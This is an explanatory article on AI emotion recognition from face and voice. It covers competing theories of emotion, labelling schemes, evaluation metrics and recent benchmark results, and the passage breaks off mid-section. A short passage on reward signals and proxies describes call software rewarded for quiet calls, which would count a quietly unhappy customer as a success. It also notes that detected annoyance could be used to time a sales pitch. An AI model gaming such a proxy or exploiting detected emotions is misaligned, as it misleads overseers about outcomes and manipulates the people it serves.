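# Emotion recognition by AI systems, and whether it supports safe behaviour

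## What it means for a machine to recognise an emotion

Emotion recognition is the inference of a person's emotional state, or of the emotion they express, from observable signals such as their face, voice, pulse or choice of words. AI systems typically learn to do this from recordings that people have labelled with emotions, and then predict the label for a new recording. This matters to AI safety because some people hope that a machine able to detect human happiness or distress could be motivated by it to treat people well. A more modest idea is to have the system alert a human, or tighten a safeguard, when a user seems to be in trouble. Both ideas depend on what the system's output actually measures.

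A woman rings her bank about a charge she doesn't recognise. The agent tells her the refund will take three weeks. She says "That's fine" in a flat voice, and software monitoring the call has to interpret her reply.

Four questions are easy to confuse here. The first is what she expressed, which was agreement in her words and something cooler in her tone. The second is what observers perceive, and five people who hear the clip may split between annoyance, tiredness and nothing much. The third is what she feels. She is the best authority on that, though an imperfect one, and she may have been reading an email while she spoke. The fourth is whether the system should respond by apologising, offering a supervisor or simply continuing with the refund. All five listeners could agree that she was annoyed and be wrong, and even a system that correctly identified her annoyance could use it to time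 a sales pitch.

### Three accounts of emotion

Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, and so about what her voice could give away.

Ekman's *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992) is a classic statement of the theory of basic emotions. Under this theory, anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise are separate emotions, and each evolved because it prepared our ancestors to deal quickly with a recurring situation such as a danger or a loss. Ekman listed nine characteristics of a basic emotion, including that it has a distinctive universal signal and a distinctive physiology, starts quickly, lasts briefly and comes unbidden. He also described each emotion as a family of related states. He and his colleague Wallace Friesen had found more than 60 expressions of anger, which all share lowered brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips. He supposed that the other features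 of the expression vary with such things as whether the person is controlling the anger or faking it, so a flat "that's fine" could be controlled anger.

He had much less evidence about the voice. He expected each of these emotions to have its own vocal expression, but conceded that nobody had yet shown this across Western and non-Western cultures. He also left felt experience off his list of nine, because too little was known about how feelings map onto the rest. That omission matters for anyone who wants to infer a feeling from a signal.

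Later versions of the theory are looser. *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011) expands the list to at least 12 characteristics and describes emotions as preprogrammed responses that a person's life also shapes. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend the theory in Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, now treat an expression as something that unfolds over time and includes the voice and body, rather than as a momentary change in the face.

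The theory of constructed emotion, as Barrett and Lida describe it in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, starts from the fact that a brain receives sensory signals but not their causes. It must infer the causes in time to act and to manage the body's energy, and it does so by reassembling past experiences that resemble the present in some useful respect. If those were experiences of anger, a pounding heart becomes part of an instance of anger. The heartbeat has no emotional meaning of its own, and Barrett and Lida compare it to a dandelion, which can be food in a salad, a weed in a garden or a flower in a bouquet. An angry person may scowl, cry, freeze or laugh, and a smile may serve to intimidate. They think this variation follows the person's goals and circumstances, and they expect far more of it than a theory of fixed emotion types can accommodate.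 If they are right, the flat voice on the phone has no fixed meaning. A listener would need to know the situation, and ideally how this particular woman has behaved in similar ones.

Appraisal theorists look at what an event means to the person. Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, in *Appraisal theories of emotion*, define an emotion as a process made up of an evaluation of the situation (the appraisal), a readiness to act, bodily responses, expression and other behaviour, and feeling. The appraisal largely drives the rest. It covers whether the event touches something the person cares about, whether it helps or obstructs, how certain it is, who caused it and whether anything can change it. In their example, a woman blames her neighbour for her lack of sleep and doesn't know whether she can do anything about it. The bank's caller may well be angry if she holds the bank responsible for a needless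 delay, but she may be pleased if she had expected to wait six weeks. The same appraisal should generally produce the same emotion, even though people can respond to the same event with different emotions.

Knowing what happened to someone can tell us little about what they feel, because people react to the same event with different emotions. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) reports what more than 3,000 working adults in different countries said they would feel if they overheard two friends saying unpleasant things about them at a party. From a fixed list, 42.8% chose anger, 38.3% sadness, 23.8% contempt and 14.2% good humour, and many chose more than one. These answers are about an imagined party and come from an unpublished manuscript, so I would treat the percentages as approximate.

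*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a proposal from appraisal theory that particular appraisals produce particular parts of a facial expression. Under this proposal, an observer first infers the appraisals from the expression, then names the emotion.

Theorists also dispute how deep the disagreement goes. Scherer and Moors think most theorists broadly agree about the process and differ in which part they study. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, call basic emotion theory and their own theory irreconcilable, because the two rest on incommensurate assumptions and need different tests. If Ekman is right, better recordings of faces should make an emotion detector more accurate, although Barrett's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) disputes that faces are so consistent.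 No recording of the signal alone will ever be enough if Barrett is right. An appraisal theorist would want to know the caller's goals, such as what she hoped for when she rang.

### Categories, scales and the source of the label

A system can report an emotion as a category label, such as "angry", "sad" or "neutral", or as a position on scales. The scales are usually valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. A system might label the caller "annoyed", or rate the caller's state as slightly unpleasant and low in arousal.

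Categories are easy to act on, but a system that must pick exactly one cannot represent the answers of the many people at the imagined party who picked two. Scales capture degrees but lose distinctions that matter. Anger and fear can both be unpleasant and highly activated, yet a frightened caller needs different handling from an angry one. Ekman once believed that a pleasant–unpleasant scale was sufficient, but changed his mind when he and others found evidence that certain facial expressions were universal.

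Whichever vocabulary a system uses, it learns from recordings that people have labelled, usually in one of three ways. An assigned label is the emotion an actor was told to perform. An observer label is the emotion other people say they see or hear in the recording. A self-report label is the emotion the recorded person says they felt.

In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) studied Emozionalmente, a crowdsourced collection of simulated emotional speech in Italian. Each clip is labelled with the emotion the speaker was asked to express and the judgements of five listeners. The researchers argue that the requested emotion is a good record of how the clip was made, but not an observation of what a listener heard, and still less of what the speaker felt. Their models mostly confused the same pairs of emotions that human listeners confused,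 so some apparent machine error may come from ambiguity in the clips.

For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), researchers collected customer-service conversations in which the participants labelled their own emotions and three outside annotators labelled the same messages. The participants occasionally chose the option "label not found", but the annotators never did. This small difference suggests that outsiders can find a word for a feeling even when the person having it can't. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) examines how well observer labels predict self-reports.

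The three labels roughly match three of the questions about the caller: what she expressed, what others perceive and what she feels. The match is loose for expression because nobody told her to perform anything. None of the labels bears directly on what the system should do.

### From signal to use

Most systems share one design, which Shou, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning*, write down as a chain of functions. It begins with a signal, here two seconds of audio and perhaps a transcript. A feature extractor turns the signal into numbers, such as measures of pitch and loudness, or quantities that a neural network has learned to compute for itself. Where there are several signals, a further step fuses their features into a single representation, $z$. The model then gives each possible emotion $y$ a probability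 and returns the most probable one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid z; \theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them to minimise the average error against the labels. For categories, the usual error measure is cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigns little probability to the labelled emotion. For scales, it is often the squared distance between the prediction and the label.

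The system therefore learns to predict labels. If it is trained on listeners' judgements, it will at best predict what listeners would say about the caller. If she was reading her email, the listeners will be wrong about her feelings, and the system will make the same mistake.

Multimodal language models, which take images, audio or video as input as well as text, combine most of these steps in one network. Connector modules convert the features of sound and video into a form that the language model can process. Shou and colleagues note that some of these models can do the task without additional training data for it. This avoids the need to label more data for training, but anyone evaluating such a model still has to choose a kind of label to check it against.

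The formula ends with a label. An apology, a note in a file or an alert to a supervisor may then depend on that label, and whoever designs that step has to decide what each label should trigger.

### Measuring how good a system is

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that match the label. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% for two equally common emotions and about 17% for six.

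Emotions are seldom equally common, though. The base rate of an emotion is the share of cases in which it occurs, and for distress it is presumably low on most phone lines. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 calls to compare a system that always answers "neutral" with a working detector that makes mistakes.

| Label on the call | Calls with that label | Correct: always "neutral" | Correct: working detector | Times the detector gave this answer |
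|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 900 | 900 | 780 | 800 |
| Angry | 60 | 0 | 42 | 116 |
| Distressed | 40 | 0 | 28 | 84 |
| All calls | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 850 (85%) | 1,000 |

On accuracy the useless system wins, 90% to 85%.

Recall and precision expose it. Recall is the share of true cases that a system finds: the detector found 28 of the 40 distressed callers, or 70%, and the always-neutral system found none. Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are right. The detector answered "distressed" 84 times and was right 28 times, a precision of 33%. The F1 score combines the two for each emotion:

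$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. The detector scores 0.62 and the always-neutral system scores 0.32, counting any emotion it never names as zero. Some researchers average only the recalls, which is called unweighted average recall or balanced accuracy. By this measure the detector scores 76% and the always-neutral system scores 33%, which is chance level for three emotions.

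Precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose the same detector moves to a line where only 4 callers in 1,000 are distressed. It still finds 70% of them and still raises a false distress alert on about 6% of everyone else. That makes about 3 true alerts and 58 false ones, so roughly one alert in twenty is right, where it used to be one in three, even though the detector is no worse. A bank can therefore learn very little about precision on its own phone line from a test set with plenty of distressed people in it.

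A system trained on recordings of a speaker can exploit that speaker's habits when it is tested on the same person. A person-independent test, which uses only people who are not in the training data, is therefore more informative. For voices, the usual term is speaker-independent.

For scales such as valence and arousal there is no simple right or wrong answer to count, and researchers often use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

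$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here $x$ stands for the system's predictions and $y$ for the labels. Each $\mu$ is an average, each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation (how widely the values spread), and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels. A CCC of 1 means every prediction equals its label, and 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

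Ordinary correlation measures only whether predictions rise and fall with the labels. The CCC also falls when predictions are too high or too low overall, or when they vary too little or too much. Suppose five clips have arousal labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a system predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.5 because every prediction is two points too high. A system that predicts 2.8, 2.9, 3, 3.1 and 3.2 also has a correlation of 1, but its CCC is about 0.2 because its predictions vary too little.

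### Empathy, rewards and proxies

A good score on any of these measures shows that a system can predict a label, but not that it would use the prediction kindly. Four more terms help to distinguish the two.

Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone else feels, without necessarily caring about it. Skilled con men, for example, have a lot of it. In affective empathy, someone else's state changes one's own, and therefore one's motivation. An emotion detector has at most something like cognitive empathy.

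A reward signal is the number that training pushes a learning system to increase, so it is the obvious place to give a machine a motive. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one actually wants, such as a smile for happiness. If a bank rewarded its call software for every call that ended without a raised voice, a quiet voice would be a proxy for a satisfied customer, and an unhappy customer who quietly said "that's fine" would count as a success.

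## Reading emotion from the face

If the bank's caller switches to a video call, the software can analyse her face as well as her voice. Reading a face involves describing how it has moved and deciding what the movement means. Computers have become fairly good at describing the movement, and the scientific dispute is mostly about interpreting it.

### From pixels to a label

The software must first find the face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions. Researchers took one frame per second, located the face with a detection program and cropped out the rest of the picture. Cropping simplifies the computer's task, but it also removes the room and anyone else in it.

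Researchers usually describe facial muscle movements with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Friesen first published in 1978. It divides visible movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to a muscle or group of muscles. Lowering the brows is unit 4, raising the upper eyelids is 5, tightening the lids is 7 and tightening the lips is 23. Together these four make the scowl that basic emotion theorists propose as the expression of anger. FACS only describes movement, so a coder who records all four units is not claiming that the person is angry.

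Human coders train for weeks and work through video frame by frame, which is far too slow for millions of images. Software can do part of the job. Barrett and four co-authors reported in a 2019 review that the programs matched expert coders more than 90% of the time when people posed facing the camera in good light. On more varied images, in a 2017 competition, accuracy fell below 83% and the F1 score below 0.65. Those figures are old, and the reviewers expected the programs to improve. Even so, for *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues coded the actors' faces by hand because their certified coders found that the software got certain units systematically wrong.

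A classifier trained on labelled faces then assigns an emotion to the movements. Some systems skip the action units and classify the cropped face directly. A multimodal language model can also be given a photograph and asked to pick an emotion from a list. Nobody programs these models specifically for the task, and *Understanding Naturalistic Facial Expressions with Deep Learning and Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes their ability to the scale of their training data. The photograph may show the room as well as the face, which ought to help, but the model does not have to produce a list of action units that a human coder could check.

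### Four tests for a scowl

Software that labels a scowling caller "angry" infers a feeling from a facial movement. Barrett's review sets four tests that such an inference has to pass. She and her colleagues examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Two of the five reviewers offered their own earlier papers as examples of a common flaw, showing participants only stereotyped poses.

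Reliability is how often a facial movement accompanies an emotion, for example the probability that an angry person scowls, $P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{anger})$. The reviewers count 70% or more as strong evidence, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak.

A scowl is specific to anger only if people rarely scowl when they are not angry. If someone scowls at spreadsheets, bright sunlight and bad news, her scowl is weak evidence that she is angry, even if she also scowls every time she is angry.

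Generalisability means that both results hold across studies, in ordinary life as well as in the laboratory, and in different populations. (For remote small-scale societies, the reviewers could not find a single study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion.)

Validity is whether the person making the face is really in the emotional state. This is the hardest test because researchers have no independent measure of anger to compare the face with. Blood pressure, for instance, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. Researchers instead rely on participants' reports, observers' judgements, or their own assumption that a certain film clip makes people angry, so every published link between a face and an emotion depends partly on somebody's judgement.

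### How often people scowl

To assess reliability, the reviewers use a meta-analysis by Duran and Fernandez-Dols of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 19% of emotional episodes, and the averages for individual emotions ranged from 15% to 25%. An earlier version of the meta-analysis counted partial matches, such as a lowered brow alone, and the figures for complete expressions were lower still. Le Mau and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 76 studies that puts the average at 22%.

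Le Mau and colleagues also cite Barrett's review for the claim that people scowl about 30% of the time when angry. The range in the review is lower, so 30% is a generous estimate.

Smiles aren't a much better guide to emotion. The review describes two field studies in which researchers looked for the "Duchenne" smile in judo fighters who had just won a match. This smile raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, and is often taken as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study smiled this way, all of them while interacting with other people, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than a fighter's reported happiness did.

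Most studies of adults did not report how often people scowl when they are not angry, and the reviewers list the specificity of adults' spontaneous expressions as "unknown". This is a serious gap, because how well a scowl indicates anger depends heavily on that rate.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that people scowl in 30% of angry episodes and in 10% of all other episodes, and that 5% of episodes are angry. Out of 1,000 episodes, 50 are angry and 15 of those include a scowl. The other 950 include 95 scowls. That makes 110 scowls, of which 15 mean anger:

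$$P(\text{anger} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.14$$

A scowl is still evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 5% to 14%. But software that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about six times in seven and would miss 35 of the 50 angry episodes.

Even if people scowled in every angry episode, a scowl would mean anger only 34% of the time. If they instead kept scowling in 30% of angry episodes but scowled in only 2% of the others, the figure would be 44%.

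### What professional actors do

Perhaps laboratory volunteers' faces are muted because they don't feel very much while watching a film clip. Le Mau and colleagues, including Barrett, instead studied photographs of professional actors, who make emotions visible for a living. The photographer Howard Schatz had given the actors well-developed scenarios and photographed their responses. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a Porsche reverses into his Harley.

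The researchers used 604 of these photographs, which show 155 actors. They asked 839 online participants to read the scenarios without seeing the faces and rate how strongly each evoked 13 emotions: amusement, anger, awe, contempt, disgust, embarrassment, fear, happiness, interest, pride, sadness, shame and surprise. The researchers then assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion. Three trained coders recorded the action units in each face.

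The researchers then compared each pose with the expression that basic emotion theorists propose for that emotion:

$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{number of action units in both}}{\text{total number of action units across the two}}$$

A score of 1 means the two are identical and 0 means they share nothing. Scores from 0.4 up to 0.7 counted as moderate.

Only fear, happiness and surprise reached both moderate reliability (median scores of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.44) and moderate specificity. Awe scored 0.63 for reliability, but only two photographs fell into that category. Anger, with 128 photographs, did worse. The actors scowled in about 30% of their anger poses, and half of all their scowls were for scenarios that were not about anger.

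That last figure allows a rough check on the scowl calculation. If 30% of the 128 anger poses were scowls, there were about 38 of them, and the other 476 photographs contained an equal number. So the actors scowled in about 8% of the scenarios that were not about anger, close to the invented 10%. These are acted faces and the researchers' counting rules were more complicated than this, but 10% doesn't look like an absurd guess.

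When the researchers kept only the 444 most intense scenarios, the average share of matching poses that came from the wrong kind of scenario rose from 58% to 77% across nine emotions. Basic emotion theory would predict the opposite, with clearer expressions in more intense situations. The researchers suggest that intense situations may evoke several emotions at once, and participants did tend to see more emotions in those scenarios.

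Context also affected how people judged the photographs. A second group of participants rated the faces, either alone or with the scenario. Their ratings of the face and scenario together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median correlation 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). The scenario contributed more than the face for every emotion except anger.

The low match scores are slightly weaker evidence against the stereotypes than they appear. Two trained coders' descriptions of the same photograph had a median match of only 0.71 on the same scale, so even a perfect stereotype might not have scored near 1. A still photograph also doesn't capture the timing of an expression, and all the scenarios came from one photographer working in North America. But these limits don't explain why so many of the scowls appeared in the wrong scenarios.

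### The case for universal expressions

Defenders of basic emotion theory can fairly reply that they don't claim each emotion has one fixed face. Keltner and Cordaro, quoted in Barrett's review, explicitly deny any one-to-one correspondence between facial movements and emotional experiences. Theorists on their side explain variation in expressions by cultural "dialects" and rules about what one may show in public, as well as by the self-control and faking that Ekman mentioned. The theory is also not a fringe position. In a survey that Ekman published in 2016, 119 of the 149 emotion researchers who responded saw compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice, although he didn't ask them how much expressions vary.

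Their most impressive evidence comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether people in different parts of the world make similar faces in similar situations. The researchers trained a neural network to do this because answering the question by hand would have meant watching millions of hours of footage, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). They applied it to some 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*. Expressions that people perceive as awe, for example, were associated with fireworks, toys and dance, according to Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture*.

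Each of the 16 kinds of expression had its own pattern of associated contexts, and these patterns were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. Keltner told Anwar, who covered the work for UC Berkeley, that these findings support Darwin's theory of universal emotional expression.

This is strong evidence that facial behaviour is not arbitrary, and it avoids the artificiality of the laboratory. It is much less useful for building an emotion detector. The 70% describes how well a pattern of associations carries over from one region to another, not the chance of being right about a particular face. A weak tendency can be the same everywhere. If people at weddings all over the world smiled slightly more than people elsewhere, the association would be universal, but a smile would still be a poor way to detect a wedding. The clips also show what was happening around people, not what they felt, and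 a guest may smile at a wedding out of politeness.

Later work by some of the same researchers looks for more than six emotions. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate the expressions in 4,659 photographs and to rate what each expression conveyed, choosing among 48 emotions and mental states. Using a neural network, they found 28 distinct dimensions in the meanings people gave to the faces. Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, which sells software for measuring expressions. Their result concerns what a face conveys to others, so it is stronger evidence of how observers label expressions than of what people feel.

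The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Barrett and her co-authors mainly tested a small set of fixed expressions, and they accept that facial movements might become diagnostic of emotion if researchers measured them in much more detail, over time and in context. Cowen and colleagues have done some of this. Neither result justifies a company inferring anger from a cropped picture of a scowl.

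### What language models score

Older multimodal models already did well on posed faces. eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises a test of three of them on NimStim, a standard collection of photographs of posed expressions. GPT-4o named the intended emotion 86% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. Happy and neutral or calm faces were among the easiest, but the models mistook fear for surprise in 36–52% of cases. According to the summary, the two best models rivalled human performance, and accuracy did not differ by the actors' sex or race.

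Companies have since replaced all three models, but academic tests can still use older ones. *Lightweight audio-visual sentiment analysis with dynamic mouth-state modeling and multimodal LLM benchmarking* tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on whether they could classify acted faces and voices as positive, neutral or negative.

AIMultiple, a consultancy, has tested models from 2026, though its test deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study. It showed 12 models the same 70 photographs five times each and asked them to choose among seven emotions. Gemini 3.7 Flash came first with 67% and GLM-5V Turbo last with 51%, but with so few photographs the differences between models were not statistically significant. An older model, o4 Mini High, had scored 69% on the same photographs in January.

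Accuracy varied widely between emotions. The models identified 89% of the happy faces, 38% of the frightened ones and 22% of the angry ones, where guessing would give about 14%. Some of the apparent errors may come from incorrect labels. One face was labelled "angry", but the models called it sad in 59 out of 60 attempts, and on five of the 70 photographs all 12 models gave answers that differed from the label. The models could instead share a weakness that explains these results.

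The 86% and 67% figures come from different photographs and labels, so the gap between them is not evidence that models have got worse. The photographs and labels seem to matter more than the choice of recent model.

### Why posed photographs are easier

Le Mau and colleagues list NimStim among the face collections in which people pose the expressions that basic emotion theorists propose. A model that has learned these stereotyped expressions will do well on such collections. Early researchers also picked their test faces from much larger sets, in some cases choosing a few exaggerated poses from several thousand.

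People know these stereotypes and can produce them on request. Barrett's review describes a study in which students in five countries heard prompts such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it" and posed a suitable face. Their poses for anger, fear and surprise agreed moderately or strongly across countries. Spontaneous expressions match the stereotypes far less often. A model that scores 86% on posed faces has therefore matched the labels assigned to the poses, whether or not the people posing felt those emotions.

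The mix of emotions in a test also raises accuracy. If a test has seven equally common emotions, and posers scowl in 90% of the angry photographs and 2% of the others, the crude rule "a scowl means anger" is right for 88% of scowls. In the earlier example from ordinary life, it was right for only 14%, because anger is less common there, angry people scowl less often, and everyone else scowls more often.

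Test photographs usually come with a short list of answers, one of which is defined as correct. Outside the test, a face may show two emotions or none, and the person may simply be concentrating. Poor lighting or a face half turned from the camera can make even action units harder to detect. A person scowling on a video call about a refund could be reacting to the refund, an email or the sun in her eyes, and a system that sees only her cropped face cannot tell which.

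## Reading emotion from the voice

On an ordinary phone call, the bank can analyse only the caller's voice and her words. Four properties of the voice matter most. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, loudness on how strong the sound is, and tempo on how fast she speaks and where she pauses. Timbre, which includes breathiness and strain, makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness. All four change with emotion, but also with age, accent, a cold and the quality of the phone line, so the software has to tell these causes apart.

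### From sound to numbers

Older systems measure these properties with formulas that engineers wrote by hand, and some newer systems still use such formulas. *MATER* (Jon, Jin and colleagues, 2025) computes 22 of these measurements for each word and 34 for each whole clip. They cover loudness, pauses and two kinds of roughness, called jitter and shimmer. Jitter is how much the pitch varies from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer is the same for loudness. People can inspect these measurements, but the system can use only what somebody thought to measure.

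Most current systems start from a speech encoder, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of speech how to turn sound into useful numbers. One of the best known, wav2vec2, learned from 960 hours of unlabelled recordings. In training, it had to pick out the hidden part of a recording from several candidates. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the right answers come from the recordings themselves. WavLM learned in a similar way from speech that included noise and echoes. Whisper, a speech recogniser, learned from transcribed speech instead. *Advancing Emotion Recognition via Ensemble Learning* (Shi, Mi and colleagues, 2025) puts the amount at about 680,000 hours.

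None of this training requires emotion labels. To build an emotion detector, researchers run a clip through the encoder, which returns a list of numbers (1,024 in the large version of WavLM) for each short slice of sound. They typically average these lists over the clip and train a small classifier to predict the emotion from the average. They can leave the encoder frozen or fine-tune it by training it along with the classifier. The choice of encoder matters a good deal. *Interactive Fusion of Multi-View Speech Embeddings via Pretrained Large-Scale Speech Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four encoders on the same podcast clips, and the average CCC ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

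Multimodal language models that accept audio use speech encoders too. A developer can send such a model a recording and ask it to pick an emotion from a list. Some researchers fine-tune these models to recognise emotion, as Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025) did in *ABHINAYA*.

### Why arousal is easier to hear than valence

People who are highly aroused tend to speak louder, faster and at a higher pitch, whether they are overjoyed or frightened. Tone of voice is therefore a fairly direct guide to arousal, but a poorer guide to valence, which often depends on the words. When Jon and colleagues gave their system a transcript as well as the sound, its CCC for valence rose from 0.735 to 0.764, while its CCC for arousal barely changed, from 0.693 to 0.695.

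The gap used to be much wider. According to *EMOVOME* (2024), the best valence score on podcast speech was once 0.377. It rose to 0.627 when researchers fine-tuned a pretrained encoder under the guidance of a second model that had both text and audio, and the same system scored 0.757 for arousal. Another team later reached 0.638 for valence from audio alone. These gains may reflect the words spoken rather than better detection of pleasure in the tone of voice, since an encoder may pick up some of the words' meaning without a transcript.

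### Eight emotions in podcasts

In 2025, Interspeech, an annual conference on speech research, hosted a competition that tested emotion recognition on natural speech. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), who organised it, report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that 93 research teams took part. The clips came from podcasts, and at least five observers labelled each one. Teams received about 116,000 clips from 2,826 speakers to develop their systems. The test used 3,200 clips from other speakers, divided equally among anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

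The two tasks were to name the emotion category and to predict valence, arousal and dominance (how weak or strong the speaker sounds).

| Measure | Organisers' baseline | Winning system |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, eight categories | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, eight categories | 36% | 43% |
| CCC for valence | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| CCC for arousal | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| CCC for dominance | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) won the category task with *MEDUSA*, which combines 14 models. Twelve of them use an automatic transcript as well as the sound. Combining so many models helped relatively little. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, report a macro-F1 above 0.40 from a single system. They put the best score in a similar competition the year before at around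 0.35, so the field is improving, but not quickly.

The best entry's accuracy of 43% is more than three times chance, but it was still wrong more often than right. The test was harder than most phone lines in that it included distinctions a bank seldom needs, such as telling contempt from disgust. But it was also easier, because the organisers left out clips on which the annotators could not agree, while a phone system has to handle callers whose tone is ambiguous. Such clips made up about 19% of the training data. Neither winning paper reports how often a new human listener would match the majority label, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement remains.

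The mix of emotions in the clips also affects how well a system appears to perform. On the development clips, where neutral and happy speech was common, the best combination that Feng and colleagues tried had an accuracy of 57% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43. Macro-F1 gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones, and a company advertising its product would presumably quote the higher accuracy figure instead.

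Much of the accuracy came from the words people said. On the competition's validation clips, Shi and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 32% from a basic speech encoder and the same from a text model that saw only the transcript. Combining improved versions of both with a second speech encoder raised it to 42%. This is encouraging for a system that can use everything a person says, but less so for the bank's caller, who said "That's fine".

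The scales tell a similar story. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, won that task with an average CCC of 0.608, against a baseline of 0.580. Valence came out slightly ahead of arousal, contrary to what tone of voice alone would lead one to expect, and the encoders' grasp of the words is the likeliest reason. (The winners list their valence and arousal scores under the opposite headings. This is probably a slip, because they also reverse the baseline scores that two other teams give.)

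### Familiar voices and new ones

Many published results are far higher than 43%, with accuracies above 90% on acted speech. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026), an audit of some of these results, explains part of the difference. It tested seven systems from five published papers on three collections of acted speech, using two methods. The first split the clips at random, so the same actors appeared in the training and test data. The second kept the test actors out of training. Accuracy was lower with the second method in all 21 comparisons, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points.

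A small neural network that Ahmed and colleagues published in 2023 had the largest drop in score. The audit tested it on SAVEE, a collection of 480 clips in which four speakers perform seven emotions. It scored 88.1% when the same speakers appeared in the training and test clips, but only 25.0% when tested on a new speaker. Guessing would score 14.3%.

Every speaker performed all seven emotions, but a network can still use a speaker's identity if it learns how that speaker performs each one. For example, one actor might go quiet when he plays anger, while another shouts. A network trained on both can identify the actor from his timbre and apply the right rule for him. It has no rule for a third actor who wasn't in its training data, and who might go quiet when he plays sadness.

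Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the losses to this kind of memorisation, but their comparison is probably also affected by near-duplicate clips. Four of the seven systems add altered copies of the clips, for example with the pitch shifted. In the random-split test, as in the original papers, the copies were made before the split, so a test clip could be an altered copy of a training clip. This could not happen in the test on new speakers. On all three collections, each of these four systems lost more than any of the other three, with losses of 29 to 63 points against 7 to 31 for the rest. Near-duplicates may therefore explain some of the largest drops. SAVEE is also tiny, and holding out one speaker leaves at most three to learn from.

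Even so, a loss of 7 to 31 points is enough to make a published ranking meaningless if some papers share speakers and others don't. The problem also affects larger collections. One of the systems that copies clips fell from 80% to 50% on a fourth collection, which has 107 speakers.

The system that used wav2vec2 kept the largest share of its accuracy on all three main collections. On EMO-DB, a set of German recordings by ten speakers, it went from 96.8% to 89.9%, the smallest loss in the audit. On SAVEE it dropped from 84.4% to 58.8%. (A network that classifies pictures of the sound lost slightly fewer points on two collections, but it had never scored above 62% in the first place.)

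Baah-Mensah and Owusu conjecture that wav2vec2's pretraining taught it to represent speech sounds while discarding much of what distinguishes one voice from another, but they tested only one system of this kind. At least two other explanations are possible. The encoder was frozen, which left the system less capacity to memorise a few actors, and the system used no altered copies.

### The same words in different tones

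The words in podcast clips can give clues to the speaker's emotion, and the audited systems are mostly older designs. *VocalAffectBench* (August 2026) tests newer commercial and open systems on tone of voice. Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues wrote each short script so that its words would fit three different emotions, then asked people to read it in all three. The benchmark contains 280 English clips from 52 speaker accounts, with 40 clips for each of seven labels. The clips average half a minute.

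The researchers work for a company, Besimple AI, and the benchmark has had far fewer independent checks than an established collection gets. A single reviewer confirmed that each performance matched the requested emotion. Agreeing that a clip sounds fearful is easier than naming the emotion without a hint, so some clips might puzzle human listeners too.

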